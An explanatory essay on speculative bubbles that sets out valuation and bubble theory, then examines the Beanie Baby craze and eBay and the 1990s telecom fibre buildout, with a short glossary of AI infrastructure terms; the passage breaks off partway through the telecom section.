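# Speculative bubbles around real technology: Beanie Babies, the 1990s telecom buildout and AI infrastructure

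## What is a bubble, and can one form around something useful?

In a speculative bubble, an asset's price exceeds the value of its income or use because buyers expect to resell it for more. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) lists famous cases including the Dutch tulip mania of 1634–37, the South Sea share scheme of 1720 and the internet shares that lost more than three quarters of their value between March and December 2000. The internet went on to change most of the economy, but many people who had bought internet shares still lost their money.

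Three more recent episodes also involved very different purchases. In the 1990s Americans bought and resold Beanie Babies, small plush toys, as if they were investments. In the same decade telecom companies laid far more optical cable than their customers needed, and much of it became dark fibre, cable that carries no traffic. Since 2023 technology companies have spent so heavily on chips and buildings for artificial intelligence that talk of a bubble has become common again. Showing that something is useful doesn't settle whether its price is justified or who ends up with the gains, but people tend to treat these as one question when they argue about such episodes.

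### What an asset is worth

The fundamental value of an asset is the income or use it will yield over its life, discounted to today. Discounting reflects the fact that a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, since a dollar now can earn a return in the meantime. If investors require 8 per cent a year, a dollar due in one year is worth about 93 cents today, and a dollar due in ten years about 46 cents. With D₁, D₂, D₃ for the income in each coming year and r for the required return, fundamental value is

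F = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

When income grows forever at a steady rate g, lower than r, the sum simplifies to F = D₁/(r − g). A share that will pay $4 next year, with a required return of 8 per cent, is worth 4/0.04, or $100, if the payment then grows by 4 per cent a year. If the payment grows by 6 per cent a year, the share is worth 4/0.02, or $200. Two more percentage points of growth therefore double the justified price, without anyone acting foolishly.

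The doubling depends on growth staying at 6 per cent forever, though. If growth runs at 6 per cent for ten years and then drops back to 4, the share is worth only about $115. So some $85 of the extra $100 rests on growth beyond the tenth year, which no one can check today. The problem is worse for a new technology, which has no long record from which to estimate g.

Two careful people can therefore value the same company very differently. Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Penn Today that fundamental value depends on the model and the assumptions, so there is no fixed number on which everyone agrees. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a survey of the theory from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gives the example of a house. Its fundamental value includes the rent it will fetch in 20, 50 and 100 years, but no one knows where people will want to live by then.

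### What makes a high price a bubble

The economist Joseph Stiglitz proposed the most widely used definition of a bubble in 1990. As *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) restates it, an asset has a bubble component if its price is high today because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow, and fundamentals do not account for that price. Whether a price of $200 is a bubble therefore depends on whether buyers would still pay it if they could never sell the asset.

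Resale demand is buying in order to sell later at a higher price, and it often grows out of ordinary buying. Goldstein describes buyers shifting from asking "What is this worth?" to asking "How much higher can it go?"

Other definitions compete with this one. The historian Charles Kindleberger defined a bubble as a rapid, unsustainable rise that ends in collapse. In Shiller's (2014) more psychological definition, news of rising prices excites investors, and the excitement spreads from person to person along with stories that seem to justify it. Neither definition separates an overpriced asset from one that has merely risen fast, and a fast rise alone is poor evidence of overpricing. According to *Why Bubbles Occur*, nearly half of the sharp run-ups in American industry shares between 1928 and 2012 did not crash in the following two years. That is a good reason to define a bubble by the gap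 between price and fundamental value, whether or not a crash follows.

### The arithmetic of a rational bubble

Stiglitz's definition can sound like a description of fools. Yet a bubble can exist, at least on paper, among buyers who all do their sums correctly. Write the price in year t as a fundamental part plus a bubble part:

Pₜ = Fₜ + Bₜ

An investor who could earn r elsewhere will hold the asset only if next year's income and next year's price together give the same return:

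(1 + r)Pₜ = Dₜ₊₁ + Pₜ₊₁

The fundamental part obeys the same rule by itself, so (1 + r)Fₜ = Dₜ₊₁ + Fₜ₊₁. Subtract this from the line above and the income cancels, leaving

Bₜ₊₁ = (1 + r)Bₜ

The bubble part of the price pays no income, so its entire return has to come from growth, and it must keep growing at the required return for anyone to keep holding it. If the share in the example is worth $100 and sells for $150, the $50 bubble has to grow to $54 next year and about $108 in ten years. The bubble exists today only because people expect it to exist tomorrow, which is why *Fama on bubbles* (Engsted, 2014) calls it a self-fulfilling expectation.

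The more likely investors think a crash is, the faster a rational bubble must grow. Suppose they think the bubble has a 10 per cent chance each year of vanishing. To give them an average return of 8 per cent a year, it must grow by 20 per cent in every year it survives (1.08 divided by 0.9). A steep rise therefore does not show that buyers have overlooked the danger.

The same equation rules out bubbles in many cases. If an asset has a known last day of trading, the final buyer will pay only for the income that remains. Each earlier buyer anticipates this, so a bubble cannot form at any earlier date either. Brunnermeier points out that close substitutes also limit a commodity's price, because users switch when it becomes too expensive. When something sells for more than it costs to make, people make more of it, so a lasting bubble requires an asset that others cannot easily copy.

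A bubble also cannot outgrow the economy that has to buy it. One that starts at 1 per cent of national income and grows by 8 per cent a year, while income grows by 4, would equal the whole of national income after about 122 years. That is too distant to worry traders, but in the model it rules the bubble out. If a bubble must end at some point, the last buyer has no reason to buy, so the buyer before has no one to sell to, and so on back to the start. Rational bubbles can survive only where the required return is no higher than the growth rate of the economy. Where that condition holds, even an object with no use can keep a price. In his MIT lecture notes, *Bubbles and Speculation*, Caballero shows that young people may sensibly buy such an object to store their savings and sell it to the next generation when they are old, much as they do with paper money.

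Evidence from British and Singaporean housing suggests that the strict theory describes real manias poorly. Under that theory, a bubble can form only in an asset with no end date. Some homes in these countries are sold with full ownership and others on leases that run for hundreds of years, so only the fully owned homes could have a bubble in their price. The economist Stefano Giglio and colleagues found that both kinds sold for the same price, even during the housing boom of the mid-2000s. Either the boom contained no bubble, or bubbles can also form in assets that have an end date.

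*Why Bubbles Occur* favours a different explanation, disagreement among investors. Suppose an asset will pay out in two years, and news about it will arrive after one, with equal odds of being good or bad. Excitable investors will value the asset at $80 after good news and $20 after bad, while stolid investors will value it at $60 or $40. Today, everyone thinks it is worth $50 to keep. But whoever owns it can sell to an excitable investor for $80 if the news is good, or to a stolid one for $40 if it is bad, for an average of $60. Ignoring interest, competition among buyers pushes today's price to $60, which is $10 more than anyone thinks the asset itself is worth. The extra $10 is the value of being able to resell it. This can happen even when the asset has a fixed end date and no investor is stupid, as long as investors interpret the same news differently and something makes it hard to bet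 against the price.

### Fama's objection and the replies to it

Eugene Fama, the Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize, has long thought the word "bubble" close to useless. His most fundamental argument is the joint-hypothesis problem. To show that a price is wrong, an economist must compare it with the right price, which has to come from a model. If the two prices differ, the error may lie in the market price or in the model. For this reason, Fama wrote in 1991 that "market efficiency per se is not testable".

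An analyst who assumes 4 per cent growth and an 8 per cent required return will find a $100 bubble in the $200 share. A second analyst, who expects 6 per cent growth, values the share at $200 and finds no bubble. A third accepts the 4 per cent growth but thinks that investors now regard the company as safer and require a return of only 6 per cent, which also gives $200. The price alone does not show which of them is right. Wang and Chen accept that this difficulty applies fully to AI shares, because one that looks expensive may be mispriced, or the analyst may have left out some future line of business.

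Fama also objected, in The Joe Walker Podcast's *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, that people identify bubbles only in hindsight, and that a price swing nobody could predict hardly fits the definition. This objection is weaker than his first. Engsted replies that a rational bubble does not imply a predictable fall. In the example above, the bubble has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each year, but the expected return stays at the ordinary 8 per cent until it does. People would therefore fail to forecast crashes whether or not such a bubble existed.

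To get around the joint-hypothesis problem, economists have looked for assets whose correct price nobody disputes. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, found one in Palm, a maker of hand-held computers. Its parent company, 3Com, sold a small part of Palm to the public in March 2000 and promised to give the rest to 3Com's shareholders within the year, at about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. A 3Com share should therefore have been worth at least one and a half Palm shares, and more once 3Com's other business and its more than $10 a share in cash and securities were counted. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, which meant a 3Com share should have been worth at least about $145, but 3Com closed at $81.81. Those prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable company, was worth minus $22 billion. Newspapers pointed this out the next day,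 but the gap lasted for months because traders who wanted to bet against Palm found its shares very costly or impossible to borrow.

Chinese put warrants are an even starker case. A put warrant gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price before a certain date, and it is worthless if the share trades far above that price. In *The Chinese Warrants Bubble*, Xiong and Yu (2011) studied more than a dozen such warrants that were certain to expire worthless between 2005 and 2008. Each changed hands nearly three times a day, at prices well above zero. Some traded for more than the maximum they could ever have paid out, according to VoxChina's *Feedback Trading and the Chinese Put Warrants Bubble*. These warrants also had an end date, yet the unravelling that theory predicts did not happen.

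Researchers can design laboratory experiments so that an asset's fair value is known. In a 1988 study that Brunnermeier describes, Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams let people trade an asset that paid a random dividend in each of 15 rounds, with odds that every player knew. The asset's fundamental value fell each round because one fewer dividend remained, but its price rose at first.

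Together these cases refute the strong claim that prices never stray from value. They help much less in judging a railway, a fibre network or a data centre, which has no twin asset for comparison and no dividends fixed by an experimenter. Statistical work offers partial help. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2019), in *Bubbles for Fama*, found that a sharp run-up in an industry's shares does not predict low returns on average but does make a crash much more likely. Alabama Public Radio (2026) reported that Greenwood does not regard such clues as decisive. Any claim that a new technology is overpriced or fairly priced is therefore only as good as the income forecast behind it.

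### Usefulness and price are separate questions

Palm also settles whether a bubble can form around something useful. Its computers were real products, and its shares were overpriced on any model one cares to choose. All four combinations of use and price are possible:

- Palm shares in March 2000: a useful product at too high a price.
- A Chinese put warrant certain to expire worthless, trading above zero: no use, and too high a price.
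- The same warrant at a price of zero: no use, and a fair price.
- Tap water sold at roughly the cost of supplying it: great use, and a fair price.

The same object can be a toy or a speculation, depending on its price and why someone buys it. A Beanie Baby is a toy when a parent buys it for a child at the shop price, but it is a speculation when someone pays a collector's price in the hope that it will rise.

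Evidence that something is useful therefore doesn't show that it is fairly priced. If investors require an 8 per cent return, a share priced for 6 per cent growth forever loses half its value when expected growth falls to 4 per cent, even though that would still be a splendid result for any business. Nor does a crash show that the thing was worthless. Many booms leave behind a real core, meaning the technology, network, marketplace or building that stays useful after prices fall.

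### Overbuilding, and who gains

A price bubble concerns what people pay for an asset, while overbuilding means building more capacity than paying users will need within the life of the equipment. Either can occur without the other. Old paintings can be overpriced, but no one can make more of them. A company can overbuild without any thought of resale if it puts up a factory with its own cash, intending to run it for decades, and misjudges demand.

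Overpricing and overbuilding often come together because high prices make it profitable to build things that aren't worth their cost. Suppose a network costs $150 million to construct and will earn income worth $100 million today. It isn't worth building, but if excited investors will pay $200 million for it, the builder makes a $50 million profit. When the price falls to $100 million, the investors have lost $100 million. Half of that went to the builder, which leaves the economy as a whole no poorer. The other $50 million was wasted on labour and materials that cost more than the network could earn. The billions reported lost in a crash are usually the total fall in prices, which is a poor measure of the waste.

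The owner's income also leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay. A project's private return is what its investors earn, and its social return is what everyone gains, including the investors. Suppose users of the network would have been willing to pay $80 million more than they did. The investors' loss and the builder's profit are unchanged, but society gets $180 million of value from $150 million of resources. A project can therefore be worth building even if it ruins its backers. The reverse also happens. Without that extra benefit to users, the builder got rich from a network that wasn't worth building. Which case a boom resembles depends on how much its users gain without paying for it, which is much harder to measure than a share price.

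### The vocabulary of AI infrastructure

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train AI models, which means adjusting the models using large amounts of data, and then to run them for users. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. They sit in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure. The equipment's useful life is the number of years it earns enough to be worth running.

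A hyperscaler is one of the few very large firms that own global networks of data centres. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) counts Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle among them. A neocloud is a newer firm, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out AI chips. The research company Gartner (2026) uses the word for cloud providers built specifically for AI and other demanding computing. Capacity's *What is a neocloud, and why does it matter for digital infrastructure?* (2026) explains that hyperscalers developed around general-purpose machines. Neoclouds often borrow to buy their chips, and The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reported that investors were worried about how much debt these young companies were taking on.

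Chips, buildings, loans and company shares are different assets, so "Is AI a bubble?" is several questions. Wang and Chen argue for judging each layer of the industry separately, and the theory supports this. GPUs wear out or fall behind, and factories can make more of them. This makes a lasting bubble in the chips themselves less likely and overbuilding more likely, though the Chinese warrants show that a bubble can form even in an asset with an end date. The equipment's value also depends less on growth in the distant future than on how long it keeps earning. At an 8 per cent required return, a server that brings in $10,000 a year after running costs is worth about $26,000 if it lasts three years and about $40,000 if it lasts five. Shares have no expiry date, so their price can include investors' hopes for decades ahead. Because a hyperscaler does not plan to sell the data centres it builds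 for its own services, building too many would be overbuilding, and any bubble would be in its shares.

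## What happened with Beanie Babies, and what in the craze was real?

Beanie Babies were toys filled with plastic pellets, and each came with a name, a birthday and a heart-shaped paper tag. Ty Inc., a toy company near Chicago wholly owned by its founder, Ty Warner, began selling them in 1993 for about $5 each. By 1998 adults were paying hundreds or thousands of dollars for some of them, and in 1999 the resale market collapsed. Over the same years eBay, the auction website where people bought and sold many of the toys, grew from a sole proprietorship into a company with ten million users.

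### A price set too low on purpose

One of the clearest accounts of Ty's method comes from a trademark case. Ruth Perryman sold second-hand plush toys, most of them Ty's, through a website called bargainbeanies.com. Ty sued her in 1999, and a lower court barred her from using the word "beanies" in her business name. On appeal, in *Ty Inc. v. Ruth Perryman*, the federal judge Richard Posner (2002) lifted most of the ban, reasoning that nobody can sell a branded product without naming the brand. He kept the ban only for toys that Ty hadn't made, which were about a fifth of her sales.

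To reach that ruling, Posner had to explain why Perryman had a business. He wrote that Ty deliberately made fewer of each toy than people wanted at its very low price, mainly so that children would nag their parents for the newest toy before it ran out. The shortage also created a resale market, where buyers bid up the price of scarce toys until demand matched supply. Posner called this market the result, "either intended or foreseen, of a deliberate marketing strategy", and did not say which.

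Suppose Ty makes 100,000 of a new bear, and 300,000 people would buy one at $5 but only 100,000 would at $20. If Ty charges $5, the bears sell out, 200,000 people go without one, and anyone who got a bear can resell it for about $20. The higher resale price does not yet make this a bubble, because a parent who pays it may want the bear for a child. The resale then moves the bear to someone who wants it more than the seller did.

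*Posner on Beanie Babies* (William Landes, 2007) suggests that shortages gave Ty free advertising, through news stories and conversation, in return for the money it seems to have given up by charging only $5. (Landes taught law and economics at the University of Chicago and often wrote with Posner, so his agreement with Posner is not independent support.) The advertising helped sell other Beanie Babies too, because only particular designs were ever in short supply. By 2007 Ty had produced more than 800 types, and a family that couldn't find the newest bear could usually buy a different animal.

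Ty also "retired" designs, meaning that it stopped making them. This gave people a new reason to buy, because the number of toys of a retired design could only fall, and one in good condition might be worth keeping. Landes dates the collectors' craze from 1997, when Ty retired the nine original animals, but the toys were popular before that. An excerpt from Zac Bissonnette's book *The Great Beanie Baby Bubble*, which accompanies WPSU's *The Beanie Baby Boom And Bust* (2015), describes a Chicago saleswoman, Andi Van Guilder, whose phones had been ringing with orders since about the start of 1996.

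Ty made its money by selling large numbers of toys to shops, and it received nothing more when a toy was later resold, whether for $30 or $3,000. According to Bissonnette, the company's sales passed $1.4 billion in 1998, nearly all from toys that shops bought at $2.50 each. That comes to about 560 million toys in one year, or two for every person in the United States. Warner told his then girlfriend that the company had earned $700 million before tax, which works out at about $1.25 a toy.

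### From toy to investment

Landes explains that buyers and sellers in a resale market for collectibles need to know which types exist, what condition they are in, what they cost and who has them. Publishers supplied much of this information. Quimbee's *Ty Inc. v. Publications International Ltd* describes one collector's guide that printed a picture of each animal with its release date, retirement date and estimated value. A self-published book with ten-year price predictions sold more than three million copies, and the magazine *Mary Beth's Beanie World* reached a million paid copies a month. Ty also went to court over the guides, and Posner thought it was stretching its copyrights to control the market for them.

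Some of the people who published prices may have had toys to sell. TyCollector's *The Rise and Fall of the Beanie Baby Gamblers* blames a small group of speculators around Chicago. By this account, from 1997 they hoarded Beanie Babies while publishing books, magazines and internet posts about how rare and valuable the toys would become. TyCollector is a hobby site and may overstate the group's influence. Newspapers and national magazines also covered the craze and reached far more people.

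High published prices could also produce the shortage that seemed to justify them. If a guide lists a $5 toy at $30, every one on a shop shelf looks like a $25 profit, so people with no interest in plush animals start buying them. The shelves empty faster, parents who want a toy for a child have to look elsewhere, and the resale price rises again. The next edition of the guide then lists the higher price. This can happen without anyone lying. Shops do run out of toys, but in large part because buyers are keeping them at home to resell.

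According to Bissonnette, the first buyers were children spending their allowances, followed by their mothers. By December 1998, Van Guilder saw mostly "creepy, belligerent men" queueing at shops. An advertisement from the period sold plastic lockets to protect the paper tags of an "investment" that had risen by 8,400 per cent, a rise that would take a $5 toy to $425. The tags carried an instruction to parents to remove them before giving the toy to a child. Doing so spoiled the toy for resale, so the same Beanie Baby could hardly be both a plaything and an investment. Bissonnette writes that most collectors wouldn't let their children near the toys.

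The average resale price on eBay reached $30, six times the shop price. In September 1998 the head of a rival auction site told CBS News for *The Beanie Babies Auction Test* that many rare ones sold for $3,000 to $4,000 each and that one user had sold a set of five for $27,000.

### How the prices fell

Collectors were paying for rarity while Ty was selling hundreds of millions of toys. In *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, Zagel, the trial judge in Ty's suit against the guide's publisher, put the number of Beanie Babies distributed at over a billion. A billion toys spread across the 800 types Ty had produced by 2007 would average 1.25 million of each. The real average was higher because Ty had not yet designed all 800 when Zagel wrote. A few types were scarce. Ty made only 253 of a numbered red bear that Warner gave his staff at the 1998 Christmas party, and within weeks these were selling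 for $5,000 or more.

The common types could hold a price of $30 only while few owners tried to sell. If one in ten of the toys that Ty sold in 1998 had come onto the market, buyers would have needed about $1.7 billion to take them all at $30. Everything sold on eBay that year came to about $746 million. A collector with 500 toys could multiply 500 by the price in the guide, but only a small fraction of owners could ever have sold their collections for that much.

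Online auctions made the real supply easier to see. Collectors who relied on local shops could judge scarcity only by empty shelves, but on eBay they could search for an animal and find many other people selling it. CBS News counted 34,761 Beanie Baby auctions on the site on 23 September 1998. Anyone could see those listings months before the crash, so they cannot explain its timing on their own. They probably mattered more once prices were falling, because owners could then see others accepting less.

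Accounts differ on when the peak came. Bissonnette places it at Ty's Christmas party on 12 December 1998. CBS News had reported that September that resale prices were already far below where they had been earlier in the year, while two people who wrote a weekly price guide were calling the drop a "healthy correction". Both dates can be right, because Bissonnette's fits Ty's sales to shops and the earlier one fits resale prices. As long as a $5 toy might still fetch $15, speculators had reason to keep buying, and Ty's sales could keep growing after resale prices began to fall.

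In 1999 Ty announced that it would retire more designs, a step that had helped start the craze two years earlier, but prices did not recover. Owners already held so many of each animal that ending production made little difference to how many were for sale. In August Ty announced that it would stop making all Beanie Babies at the end of the year. It then held a public vote on whether to continue and kept making them in 2000, which gave collectors good reason to doubt any further promise of scarcity.

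Stripes, a plush tiger, sold for about $250 near the top of the market and about $10 afterwards, so a late buyer lost about $240, or 96 per cent. The toy paid no income, so a buyer at $250 who wanted the 8 per cent return used in the earlier examples had to resell it for $270 a year later. If the tiger was worth $5 to keep, the other $245 of its price depended on finding someone to buy it.

Whoever sold Stripes for $250 kept the money. If that person had bought it in a shop for $5, they gained $245 before fees, slightly more than the later owner lost. Landes reasons differently about an invented case in which misled buyers pay $10 each for 100 restored toys and then discover that the toys are worth only $6 each. He counts the $400 difference as a loss to society because the total value of the collectibles has fallen, but the seller still has the extra $400. As with the overpriced network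 in the earlier example, the waste in the Beanie Baby craze was probably much smaller than the fall in prices. It consisted of the cloth and labour in toys that people bought only to store, the plastic cases, and the hours people spent queueing and trading.

The biggest winners were the people who sold to the speculators. Van Guilder earned less than $30,000 in 1993 and more than $800,000 in commissions in 1998. Shops made about $2.50 on each toy sold at the recommended price. Warner's girlfriend, Faith McGowan, received the first of the 253 red bears at the Christmas party and quickly sold it to a dealer for a few thousand dollars.

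Many people who kept their collections got almost nothing for them. In 2010 Bissonnette watched a Massachusetts auction house sell at least 500 Beanie Babies, with their tag protectors, for less than $100 in total, or under 20 cents each. Even at an original price of $5 a toy, the collection had lost about 96 per cent of its cost. Fortune (2015) put the value of surviving toys at about 50 cents apiece and warned that the $400,000 price tags on some Princess Diana bears on eBay did not reflect what the bears sold for. A few rarities kept their value for longer, and Landes found some still selling on eBay for more than $1,000 in 2007.

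### What the craze gave eBay

eBay began in September 1995 as a website where individuals could auction their belongings to one another. Its fees in 1998 had two main parts. Sellers paid between 25 cents and $2 to list an item, whether or not it sold, and then between 1.25 and 5 per cent of the final price if it did. The company never took possession of the goods or of the buyer's payment, as eBay's *Form 10-Q* (1998), a quarterly report to American regulators, explains. A dealer with a stockroom full of Beanie Babies lost money when prices fell, but eBay had no stock to lose money on.

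eBay could earn fees whether Beanie Baby prices rose or fell, so its main risk was that people might stop trading. It earned less on each sale when prices fell. With a 25-cent listing fee and a 5 per cent charge on the sale, it would collect $1.75 on a $30 toy and 75 cents on a $10 toy. But an owner who gave up and listed a whole collection could bring in more fees than one who sold a single toy at the peak price.

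Beanie Babies suited an auction site unusually well. They were small and cheap to post, and a buyer could tell from the name and an intact tag almost exactly what would arrive. They also drew buyers and sellers to the site where each could find the most of the other. Larry Schwartz, who ran the competing site Auction Universe, told CBS News that "Beanie Babies is the acid test" of an auction site's popularity. His site had 3,454 Beanie auctions, compared with 34,761 on eBay, 2,503 on Yahoo and 3,653 on a site that sold only Beanie Babies. People who came to eBay for a Beanie Baby could also see the cameras and coins on sale there.

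It is harder to say how much eBay owed to the toys. In 1996, before the collectors' craze, the site already had about 60 categories, including stamps, coins, computers and Beanie Babies, and its sales exceeded $6 million, according to the company history *eBay Inc*. On the day of the CBS count, it also had 6,128 auctions of trading cards and other items related to the baseball player Mark McGwire. eBay would have had plenty of collectors without Ty, but it might not have pulled so far ahead of its rivals so quickly.

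### Two popular figures

Many accounts of the craze greatly overstate Beanie Baby sales on eBay. Braithwaite's *Why the Beanie Baby Bubble Burst*, for example, puts them at $500 million in a single month of 1997. According to eBay's quarterly report, sales of all goods on the site totaled $51.2 million in the first nine months of that year, including $24.3 million from July through September. The $500 million figure is nearly ten times the site's total for all nine months.

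Mental Floss' *How Playground Rumors and Artificial Scarcity Created the Billion-Dollar Beanie Baby Mania* gives a different version, in which Beanie auctions totalled roughly $500 million by 1997 and made up a little over 6 per cent of eBay's business. Those figures would put eBay's total business at around $8 billion, which it did not reach in any year before 2001.

Most likely, someone added three zeros. The website Emportop, a weak source, gives the monthly figure as just over $500,000, which eBay's accounts make plausible. Sales on eBay averaged about $8.1 million a month in the third quarter of 1997, and $500,000 is 6.2 per cent of that, close to the share Mental Floss gives.

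The other popular figure is that Beanie Babies were 10 per cent of eBay, which Bissonnette and Fortune both present as a share of sales. eBay's own figure is lower and measures listings, not sales. It disclosed in risk warnings to investors in early 1999 that Beanie Babies had "at times" accounted for about 7 per cent of its listings in the last three months of 1998. The CBS count of 34,761 Beanie auctions is roughly consistent with that, as it would be about 5 per cent of the roughly 700,000 items on eBay in October 1998.

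Beanie Babies probably made up less than 10 per cent of eBay's sales usually, so the figure of 7 per cent of listings is safer to use. eBay (1999) reported 13.6 million auctions and $307 million in sales for that quarter. Seven per cent of the auctions is about 950,000. If all of them had ended in a sale at the $30 average, the total would be $28.6 million, or 9.3 per cent of all sales. But some auctions fail, and eBay claimed the 7 per cent share only "at times".

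Even by the higher figure, eBay depended less on Beanie Babies than its reputation suggests. Ten per cent of $307 million is about $31 million. Sales on the site had grown by $112 million since the previous quarter, so losing every Beanie Baby auction would have erased about 28% of that growth.

### How eBay outlived the toys

The crash in Beanie Babies barely shows in eBay's results. The company's 1999 letter to shareholders, reprinted in A Letter Day's *Letter #16*, put the value of goods sold at $2.8 billion, up from $745 million the year before. On almost any day, about 60 per cent of that trade was in things other than collectibles, such as cars, computers and sports equipment. In January 2000, eBay (2000) reported that registered users had risen by 359 per cent during 1999, to 10.0 million. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2000 was $85.8 million, twice that of a year earlier.

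| Period | Value of goods sold on eBay | Registered users at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 1997 | $51 million | 0.2 million |
| 1998 | $746 million | 2.1 million |
| 1999 | $2.8 billion | 10.0 million |
| 2001 | $9.3 billion | 42.4 million |

The last row comes from eBay's annual report for 2001. By then, trade from new buyers and sellers was many times larger than the Beanie trade it had replaced. Collectors still use the site, and eBay (2025) named Pokémon cards and Labubu dolls, a newer plush craze, among the year's most popular collectibles.

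eBay was the real core of the episode, although it was never the thing that Beanie speculators were buying. Someone who paid $250 for Stripes had a stake in a plush tiger and none in the company that carried the auction. People who wanted a stake in eBay could buy its shares from September 1998, and these rose 163 per cent on their first day, according to CNNfn's *eBAY* (1998). Whether they were worth that much is a separate question from whether the site was useful. In early 1999 eBay itself warned investors that its valuation was extraordinarily high by conventional measures and might not last.

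### Why the craze was a nearly pure mania

A Beanie Baby pays no rent, interest or dividends, so its value can come only from the pleasure of having it or the hope of selling it. Posner compared the resale market in Beanie Babies to the one in works of art. The value of a painting comes from the same two sources, and people have paid large sums for old paintings for centuries, so a lack of income alone doesn't make a high price a bubble.

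Many adults treated Beanie Babies as investments. The collection that Bissonnette saw in 2010 came with price guides and spreadsheets of what each animal had cost and was worth in 1998 or 1999, and some of the toys were in individual plastic boxes. Their owner may have enjoyed them, but had clearly bought them to sell. This counts against the argument that the 1998 prices reflected how much collectors enjoyed the toys before they lost interest, as people do with clothes. Fama's objection applies here too, however, because nobody can observe what a plush tiger was worth to its owner. The argument works better for children, who were the first buyers and played with the toys. At $5 a Beanie Baby was a reasonable purchase for a child, so the mania was only nearly pure.

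The toys differed from old paintings most in their supply, because Ty could always make more. It could sell shops a new bear for $2.50, at a profit, while collectors were paying $30 for the previous one. Retiring a design limited the supply of that design, but each new design competed for the same collectors' money. Anyone who bought at resale prices was relying on Ty to limit its output, when Ty earned about $1.25 on every toy and sold some 560 million of them in 1998.

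## What did the telecom buildout of the 1990s destroy, and what did it leave?

Between about 1996 and 2001, American telecom companies borrowed heavily to build long-distance networks of optical fibre, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. By early 2003 dozens of these companies had gone bankrupt, and only about one in ten long-distance fibres carried any traffic. Traffic on the American internet roughly doubled every year through the boom and the bust, faster than any earlier communications service had grown, but the companies had installed far more capacity than even that growth could use.

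### Deregulation and the race to dig

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system until 1984, when an antitrust settlement broke it up. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the industry further by letting local, long-distance and cable companies enter one another's markets and making the local monopolies lease parts of their networks to newcomers. Investment had begun to rise before the act, but Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom itself from 1997 and attribute it to new technology as well as new rules.

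New companies wanted their own networks, often along the same routes. A consultant told Charles Gerena of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond that there had been trenches on every major street in Washington, D.C., as each company laid fibre beside what another had put down a month before. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

Some of the spare fibre was a sensible precaution. Digging and rights of way cost far more than the fibre itself, so a company with an open trench had good reason to lay more strands than it needed and avoid digging a second trench later. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* describes cables with up to 432 fibres, with empty ducts beside them for later use. But by the end of the boom some 40 companies had internet backbones, the main long-distance routes of the network, and many of them ran in parallel between the same big cities.

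Competition also made it harder to know how much capacity the country needed. As a monopoly, AT&T had published its traffic figures to persuade regulators to approve its expansion plans. Once AT&T had rivals, carriers treated such figures as trade secrets. Hecht explains in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that no carrier knew the total traffic or how fast its competitors were growing.

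### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The industry relied on a claim, rather than real figures, that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three months in some versions. This was about right for a short time, as the World Wide Web spread and millions of people went online for the first time. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory and later at the University of Minnesota, collected what evidence there was. His December 2002 talk, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, put American backbone traffic at 16.3 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month at the end of 1994 and about 1,500 two years later, a doubling roughly every 112 days.

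Growth then slowed sharply, but people kept repeating the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. A telecom trade association later traced it to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, which owned UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in an April 1998 report on the digital economy. In *Historical Query Concerning the Internet Bubble*, Odlyzko (2010) found that the department had cited a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which had cited UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Coffman and Odlyzko had already pointed out in *The size and growth rate of the internet* (1998) that the white paper's data ended in 1996.

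The table sets Odlyzko's estimates beside what the claim would have implied, starting from the same 1,500 terabytes in December 1996.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

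Anyone could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months with simple arithmetic. In *Internet growth*, written around the start of 2001, Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had grown at that rate since 1994, each of the world's 500 million internet users would by then be using about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most of them had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

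His own estimates are rough. Only the figures up to 1994 come from careful measurement, and by "doubling" he meant anything from 70 to 150 per cent growth a year. But a study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey, based partly on his work, also found growth of about 100 per cent a year, and the highest estimate he cited from a consulting firm was 200 per cent. Doubling every 100 days would mean growth of more than 1,100 per cent a year.

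Even so, people with a lot of money at stake kept repeating it. James Crowe, the head of the network builder Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that fibre supply therefore could not meet demand for years. Jack Grubman, Wall Street's best-known telecom analyst, called the shares of bandwidth companies "good values at any price" because nobody could predict how far demand would grow, an argument that would justify paying any amount for anything with an uncertain future.

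Many engineers knew the claim was wrong. In 2010 Odlyzko asked members of a mailing list for network operators what they had believed at the time, and posted a *Summary on Internet Traffic Growth Myths*. People who had joined the industry late, often at small, fast-growing firms, had tended to believe the claim. Veterans of large networks had not, but they kept quiet in public. Some did not want to embarrass a colleague in a small profession, and others found the claim useful when asking their bosses for money. Genuity, a backbone company, feared that reporting slower growth would make people think it was losing customers to its rivals. When Odlyzko told managers at AT&T's internet division in late 2000 that traffic was only doubling each year, many seemed disappointed, although this meant their share of the market was growing.

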